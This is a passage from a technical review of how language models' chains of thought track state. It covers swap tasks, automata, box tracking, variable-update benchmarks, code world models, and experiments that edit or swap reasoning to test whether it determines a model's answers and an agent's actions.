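At 1,000 swaps, Opus used about 25 tokens per swap and GPT-6.2 Sol about 11. On the streams of S5 elements, Qwen3.8-27B used 230 to 250 tokens per event at lengths from 8 to 32, so its chains also grew roughly in proportion to the input. The counts are not directly comparable between models, because the models tokenize text differently and Qwen's events were not room swaps.

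The length of Sonnet's chains grows almost linearly with the number of swaps. A list ten times as long took 8.9 times as many tokens, and the slight fall in tokens per swap could come from a fixed number of tokens spent on something like restating the problem. That cannot explain Sol's figures, because its tokens per swap rose before they fell. Each additional swap took about 29 tokens between 100 and 300 swaps, but only about 11 between 300 and 1,000.

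Sol may have used a more compact notation on the longest lists, such as recording only the two rooms that changed, which would save tokens but not steps. It may have combined several swaps before writing a new state, which would save both. It may also have checked shorter lists by going through them more than once, but not done so with a thousand swaps, either because it lacked room or because of its training. Or the figures may be noisy, since each is a median of five documents. OpenAI does not show the reasoning itself, so we cannot tell from the token count alone which explanation is right.

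The falling ratio can't be confidently linked to the theory, which allows chains slightly shorter than linear. Three lengths that span a factor of ten are too few to tell such a curve from a straight line, even without the noise. A chain proportional to n/log n that matched Sol's 23.9 tokens per swap at 100 swaps would use 19.3 at 300 and 15.9 at 1,000. Sol used close to that at 1,000 swaps, but it used 27.2 at 300.

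In Kraus and colleagues' plain chain, writing out the whole arrangement after every swap took 14 tokens each time, so Sonnet's 28 tokens would be enough to do the same with some words to spare. GPT-6.2 Sol probably did not write the whole arrangement every time, because its 11 tokens are only three more than the eight that models needed just to list the swapped pair in Lee's extraction runs.

A higher token count need not mean more steps. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models lists of items to count. Writing out each item once would take three or four tokens per item, but in six typical configurations the models used between 9 and 230 per item. Their chains of thought went through the list several times, in groups, with subtotals and checks. The roughly 240 tokens that Qwen3.8-27B used for each event may also repeat the same update several times.

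### List length and number of states

The room-swap documents vary only the number of updates, but an automaton can also have more states or more kinds of input. A chain that writes one state per update should be no longer with 40 states than with two, provided each state still has a short name.

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, tested this on ten tasks that they described as automata, including parity, navigation, bracket matching and following objects through a series of swaps. (This is Celine Lee, not the author of the room-swap study.) They gave no instructions about length in the prompts, sampled many answers from each model, and grouped them by number of tokens. Accuracy rose with length up to what they call the critical length, then declined.

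They then varied the number of updates and the number of states separately. Across 11 models, the correlation between the critical length and the number of updates averaged about 0.8 and was at least 0.6 for every model. The correlation with the number of states averaged about 0.2 but ranged from −0.88 to 0.84. For the older models in this study, such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the critical length therefore depended much more on the number of updates than on the number of states.

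A high correlation does not show that the chain grows linearly with the number of updates, because square-root or logarithmic growth would also correlate strongly over a modest range. The critical length is also not the shortest length that can work. The long answers in the sample often came from models whose reasoning had gone wrong, as when DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly recounted the brackets in a string of about 20 characters, so the decline after the peak may reflect the difficulty of those cases rather than harm from the extra tokens.

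The measure of states is rough as well. In the task with swapped objects, Lee and colleagues count the objects, so a problem with five people has five states, although the objects can be arranged among them in 120 ways. In a task about who tells the truth, the number of people sets both measures, so the two cannot vary separately. Even so, predicting the critical length from the two measures and keeping only answers of about that length raised most models' accuracy, typically by one to four percentage points.

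More states can even make the task easier if there are fewer kinds of update. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave models the complete transition table of an automaton, with ordinary words as the names of states and actions. They then gave one action per turn, and the model had to reply with the new state. In effect, this conversation format enforces a chain with one written state per update.

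Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated two automata with 80 transitions each, one with 40 states and two actions, the other with two states and 40 actions. After 50 turns, it was still fully accurate on the first but only about 50 percent accurate on the second, which is what guessing would give. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model struggled to find the right rule among 40 similar ones for the same state. The Qwen3 models in He and colleagues' test also had to find the right entry among 60 similar ones for each rotation.

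Accuracy collapsed when the model received two actions per turn, even though the automaton had only four states and five actions and all its rules were in the prompt. Letting the model reason before replying largely restored accuracy, because it wrote down the state after the first action. The same difficulty appeared with two events in one pass. These models must write down nearly one state per update, although a network trained for the purpose could combine several updates.

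### Counting, erasing and editing

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) shows why the number of reasoning tokens a model uses can mislead us about how many a problem requires. It gave GPT-5.2 three kinds of problem, including finding the majority bit in a string, at sizes from 5 to 101. At every level of reasoning effort above none, the model was almost always right, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with problem size. With reasoning off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. But a single layer of attention can find the majority by averaging, so neither the linear growth nor the failure without reasoning shows that a transformer needs a linear chain of thought to find it.

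Erasing the chain shows whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, which counting tokens cannot show. Without this test, Qwen3's chains on the rotation problem could be long but irrelevant to its answers. He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler of the same length, so the drop to chance must come from the missing content. However, the drop does not measure how many steps the chain contained, and the model has never written such filler and may not know how to use it. The same drop occurs on solvable groups, as it did in He and colleagues' small networks, so it shows how a given model works, not what the problem requires.

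Xin let models follow a list of box swaps up to some step, replaced the written state at that step with a different valid arrangement, and let them continue. The prompt still contained the correct list of swaps, so a model could have recomputed the true state and ignored the change. A model that depends on its chain of thought would instead apply the remaining swaps to the wrong arrangement.

The largest Qwen3 models, with 14 billion parameters, followed the altered state in their continuation and answer in 97 to 100 percent of cases. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so in only 16 to 18 percent, largely because they could not track the boxes at all. Their rate rose to about 40 percent when Xin kept only the problems on which their own steps had been right up to the change. No model returned to the true states more than 6 percent of the time. As in the small networks that Zhang and colleagues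 examined, the written state determines the next one.

This is direct evidence that each written step contributes to the computation, so these models take 24 sequential steps to work through a list of 24 swaps. But the worked examples in the prompt set that number by using one line per swap, so a model that depends fully on 24 written states might still be able to learn to write only 12.

Researchers can alter or erase chains of thought only in models that let them insert text into the reasoning. For the models that solved a thousand swaps, Lee had only the total number of tokens, the answers and the time taken. Sonnet used a steady rate of about 30 tokens per swap, which is consistent with writing the state once after each swap, but the rate would be much the same if Sonnet wrote the state after every second swap and went through the list twice.

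## Entity and program-state tracking: whether the written states carry the answer

Researchers designed the room swaps and the A5 puzzles so that almost any update can change the answer. In ordinary stories and programs, some updates don't affect the answer. A character may enter a room that the question never mentions, or a program may overwrite a variable before anything reads it. For these tasks, we therefore have to check whether one step per update is necessary, and whether the states a model writes determine its answer.

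### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster introduced a box-tracking task in 2023. The model reads a text that lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes operations that add, remove or move objects, and it completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 starts with a peach, and the text then puts a watch into it, removes a jar from Box 2 and moves an apple from Box 0 to Box 1, Box 1 ends up with the peach, the watch and the apple.

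Each of these operations names the object and the box it enters or leaves, so the last operation that names an object determines where it is. An attention head that gives more weight to later mentions could find that operation in one pass, just as it could determine the state of the lamp with separate on and off buttons. This form of the task does not in principle need a chain of thought, though one may help a model.

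Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined how models solve the task without a chain. They trained probes on the vector at the last token before the answer. One set of probes predicted which box held each object. A model that kept a running record of all the boxes should make this easy, but in CodeLlama-13B the accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, against a chance level of about 0.12. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question named, and it reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5. The model seems to collect the facts about one box once the question names it, instead of updating every box as it reads. (A simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a complicated form.)

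The model did not work through the operations layer by layer either, because the box's earlier contents appeared in about the same layers as its final contents, not in earlier ones. Li, Guo and Andreas' networks did combine permutations over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to do this with the box texts because those texts mention each object by name.

When a text removes an object from a box, the models mark the object, not the pair of object and box, and the mark makes them less likely to name that object in any box. This shortcut works in the original data, where each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues used the finding to predict new errors and tested each prediction on 300 texts. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text removes the hat from Box 0, nothing should change, but CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from Box 3 in 84 percent of cases and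 Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 percent. If the text removes a peach and later puts it into another box, CodeLlama omitted the peach in 62 percent of cases and Llama in 1 percent.

The models also carry a signal that links the removal to the right box, but it weakens as the list of operations grows. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought improves box tracking by breaking a long text into stretches short enough for this signal to persist. This is a conjecture, because their experiments used direct completion. If it is right, the chain helps by reducing the distance in the text over which the signal must last, and its length need not match the number of updates.

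*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that the box task would also be hard for humans without extra time and pen and paper, whereas people update their understanding of an ordinary story as they read. Poor scores on the task may therefore reflect the procedure it requires more than a general weakness at tracking entities.

### Cups and chess pieces

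In a game with three cups, a ball starts under one cup and each update swaps two cups without mentioning the ball, so a model cannot find the ball by looking up its last mention. In *MET-Bench*, Cohen and Mooney (2025) gave models ten such swaps in text. Models that answered directly scored about 33 percent, which is chance, and five worked examples barely helped. With a chain of thought or built-in reasoning, several models were almost perfect. The group of cup permutations is solvable, as is the group for Xin's four boxes, so complexity theory does not explain why these models needed a chain.

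Cohen and Mooney also gave the models ten chess moves and scored the share of the 64 squares they got right. Copying the starting position scores 74.9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.1 percent when it answered directly and 99.5 percent with a chain of thought. But asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 91.0 to 77.0 percent and GPT-4.1 nano's from 77.5 to 49.0 percent. Few pieces move more than once in ten moves, so a model can apply most moves independently, and it has probably seen a lot of chess notation in training. A chain here adds chances to make a mistake without adding much that the model needs. In the cup game, by contrast, each swap has a two-in-three chance of moving the ball, so almost every step depends on earlier ones.

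### Four kinds of variable update

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tests that paper's four levels of variable update separately. A generator writes a program that mixes swaps between variables with assignments of new constants, then rewrites it in three easier versions with the same number of variables and the same assignment positions. The table follows one line of such a program, where x starts at 4 and y holds 9.

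| Kind of update | The line in this version | What we need to know to find x |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | x ← 4 | Any assignment to x |
| Overwrite | x ← 9 | The last assignment to x |
| Self-increment | x ← x + 5 | The last constant given to x and every increment since |
| Swap | x ← y, one of three lines that exchange x and y | Where the value now in x has been |

The programs have between 8 and 64,000 assignments and up to 16 variables. Four recent commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to produce the final values. All four did well on the write-once and overwrite versions. On self-increments and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

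The limits of a single pass do not explain this pattern. The models failed on self-increments as well as on swaps, even though self-increments involve only solvable groups. For these groups, the same paper extends Liu and colleagues' shortcuts to a single log-precision transformer that works at every length.

It is also unclear what the result implies about chains, because the paper does not state how much the models reasoned before answering or how many tokens they wrote. If they wrote little, the failure resembles the many failures without a chain in shorter tests. If they wrote a state after every assignment, they may have made an error or reached a token limit. In the longest programs an assignment takes at most about 15 input tokens, so an input of 64,000 tokens holds roughly 4,000 assignments or more. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 25 tokens per update on room swaps, and at that rate a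 full chain would take over 100,000 tokens.

Simple inability is an unlikely explanation for at least one model, since Claude Opus 5.5 solved the room-swap documents with 1,000 swaps. A StateBench program with 1,000 swaps has about 3,000 assignments, because each swap takes three, and the same model dropped to chance in that range. But StateBench programs can have three times as many variables, and the two tests may have allowed different amounts of reasoning. Varying the reasoning budget on the same programs would separate these explanations.

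Networks that certainly wrote no chain of thought did worse. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on programs of 8 to 256 assignments, learned the write-once and overwrite versions at those lengths but did not fully learn swaps. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that passes a matrix of numbers from token to token, had perfect accuracy on the first three kinds of update up to 64,000 assignments. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 scored at chance on swaps at every length, even though the researchers wrote each problem in six styles, from program code to people moving between rooms, and kept the best score.

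To see which kind of update matters in practice, the researchers also measured the share of steps in a program at which a changed value could alter the final output. The median share was 0.08 for write-once and overwrite programs and about 0.75 for the other two versions. In CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions, many programs were near one extreme or the other. So ordinary code includes both programs where most updates hardly matter and programs where a single wrong state makes the result wrong.

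### A model that writes its state after every command

One response is to train a model to write the state after every step. A code world model learns from records of Python runs that list every variable and its value after each executed line. Given a program and an input, it alternately predicts the next command and the resulting state. Each executed command is one step, but a step takes more tokens when more variables change.

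Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, tested such a model on two sets of Python functions. It predicted 85.0 percent of the outputs correctly on CruxEval and 91.4 percent on HumanEval. Almost half of its failures on HumanEval came from running out of its 8,000 tokens, because a loop that runs many times produces a long record. Most of the other failures on CruxEval involved text strings. The model processes text as tokens rather than letter by letter, and the same characters can become different tokens depending on their neighbours, so string operations are error-prone. The string failures arise in short programs, so longer chains would not remove them.

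For longer runs, Rahmani used a test with S5 permutations written as code. Each command reassigns five variables at once, and a program has 8 to 128 commands. The following example uses three variables, which start at a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3.

| Command in the program | Correct state (a, b, c) | Command the model writes by mistake | State the model then writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c = b, c, a | 2, 3, 1 | none | 2, 3, 1 |
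| a, b, c = b, a, c | 3, 2, 1 | a, b, c = b, c, a | 3, 1, 2 |

In the second row the model updates the state correctly but applies the wrong command. Rahmani found that this was the typical error. Accuracy fell as programs grew and collapsed beyond 64 commands, although the whole program stayed in the prompt. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at every step and left only the states to the model, accuracy was 90 percent at 128 commands. If errors strike each step independently, that is about one wrong state in 1,200. (Rahmani concludes that such models can follow hundreds of steps, but 128 was the longest test.)

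The obstacle is therefore finding the next line in a list of very similar lines, as it was for Kraus and colleagues' transformers. Signposts helped those transformers, and numbering the lines might help a code world model too, but Rahmani did not test this.

This experiment also gives some evidence that the model uses the states it writes. After a wrong command, the later states followed from the wrong history, even though the correct program was still in the prompt. But Rahmani only observed these errors, so a stronger test has to change a state deliberately.

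### Changing one value and letting the model continue

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran such a test on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They first fine-tuned it to use a chain of thought to multiply two numbers digit by digit and to find the largest sum along a path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. They then took chains the trained model had written, replaced one number in each with a random one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted an edit as successful if the result matched what the new number implied.

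To multiply 8493 by 7, for instance, the chain starts with 3 × 7 = 21 and records the digit 1 and the carry 2. Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4. If the model used the new carry, it should compute 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65 for the next digit and get 59471 instead of 59451 for the product. It wrote 59471. The chain still showed 3 × 7 = 21, which gives a carry of 2, so the model must have used the written carry without recomputing it.

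On multiplications of two four-digit numbers, 7,383 of 9,999 edits succeeded, or 74 percent. The 2,616 failures had several causes.

| Failure after the edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut that bypassed the edited value | 1,291 |
| The model added the partial products wrongly | 767 |
| The model wrote a partial product that conflicted with its own digits | 496 |
| Other errors | 62 |

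Most of the shortcuts involved a factor of 0 or 1. In one chain, the model multiplied 7967 by 1000, and Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed correctly, but the model then wrote the same product as before the edit, apparently by copying 7967. The result of this sub-problem does not depend on the written digits and carries. A wrong addition does not necessarily mean the model ignored the edit, since it can use the edited value and still make a mistake later.

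Edits succeeded more often in the grid problem, but this comparison favours the grid because some edits there do not affect the final sum, so a model that ignored them would still get the expected result. Each cell's value is its own number plus the larger of the values above it and to its left. If those two values are 20 and 56, changing the 20 to 25 leaves the cell unchanged. Xin's box swaps are a cleaner test of whether a model uses its written state, because swaps are reversible and an altered arrangement always leads to a different result.

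In the same study, Zhu and colleagues shortened chains without removing steps. Removing words such as "carry" and "Result of" from the multiplication chains, leaving only numbers and symbols, hardly affected accuracy. Packing each digit and its carry into a single vector worked about as well. But when one vector covered two neighbouring cells of a five-by-five grid, each new vector could require up to three rounds of comparing and adding, and accuracy on values with more than two digits fell almost to zero. As with A5 chains that skipped products, the difficulty came from the amount of computation between written values.

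### When the answer is an action

In arithmetic, the last written state is the answer or close to it. An agent, a model that issues commands over many turns, must also choose an action that suits the state. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied two such models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in a small file system. The agent must archive the unlocked log files and never touch a locked file. It sees which files are locked at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock of a random file and announces which file it was, but not whether it is now locked. The agent therefore has to track whether each lock has been flipped an odd or even number of times.

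Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file. With reasoning before each command, the figure was 1.4 to 2.3 percent, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the model could still read. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2 percent without reasoning and 3.4 to 4.8 percent with it.

To find out which part of the reasoning helps, the researchers stopped the agents at 400 points per model and placed different text before the next command. The table gives the number of attempts that hit a locked file.

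| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| As many dots as the model's reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of all locks and locations | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The benefit depends on the content of the reasoning, since neither dots nor irrelevant reasoning provided it. Surprisingly, a correct written state was not enough. When given the table of locks, the models checked files less, moved them more, and often moved a file that the table listed as locked. In their own reasoning, the models also worked out which moves the rules allowed, which they had to do in a single forward pass when given only the table.

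The researchers then built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file started locked or unlocked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With the reasoning they wrote for the locked prompt, the models never moved the file. With the reasoning from the other prompt, which treated the file as unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The same reasoning led to a move in 45 and 41 pairs when the file really was unlocked, so the prompt's statement that the file was locked had almost no effect. This shows that the action depends on the reasoning, but the swap replaces the written lock states, the plan and the conclusion all at once, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

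A narrower edit had almost no effect. When Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock in the finished reasoning, whether the agent moved the file changed in only one pair across both models. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B's edited reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with the advice not to touch it, and the agent left it alone.

This result need not contradict Zhu and colleagues', because the two edits test different things. Suppose we change the first 4 in Ana's chain "2, 4, 4, 5" to a 1. If we delete the rest and let the model continue, a model that uses its written state answers 1, because the last two swaps do not involve room 1. If we leave the final "4, 5" in place, the same model answers 5, because the chain still ends in room 5. Mouseli and Moayedi left the rest in place, so their result shows that the command follows the conclusions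 at the end of the reasoning, but not whether the model needed the stated locks to reach those conclusions. Testing that would require cutting the reasoning after the changed lock and letting the model finish it, as Zhu and colleagues did.

In another set of pairs, the model had to track an update because the file's lock flipped once after the start. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated lock state, moving the file in 17 of 122 pairs when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When given the reasoning from the other prompt, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs, so here too the action followed the reasoning. Reasoning reduced Qwen3.5-9B's moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 of 303 pairs, but its moves of the unlocked file stayed at about 12, and exchanging the reasoning changed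 little. The evidence that Qwen3.5-9B's action follows an updated state is therefore weak.

Reasoning that determines a model's action can also lead to the wrong one. In another test, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a new event locked it. Qwen3-8B reasoned about the event and still moved the file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the file's lock had already flipped earlier in the episode. In 11 of them, the model noted in its reasoning that the lock had flipped "again" but concluded that the file was unlocked. Labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", helped the model tell similar updates apart and reduced these errors from 26 to 13 in a direct rerun.

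The length of the reasoning had little relation to the number of updates. The background job flipped at most three locks in an episode, but at the 400 stopping points Qwen3-8B wrote a median of 1,717 tokens before its command and Qwen3.5-9B wrote a median of 162.
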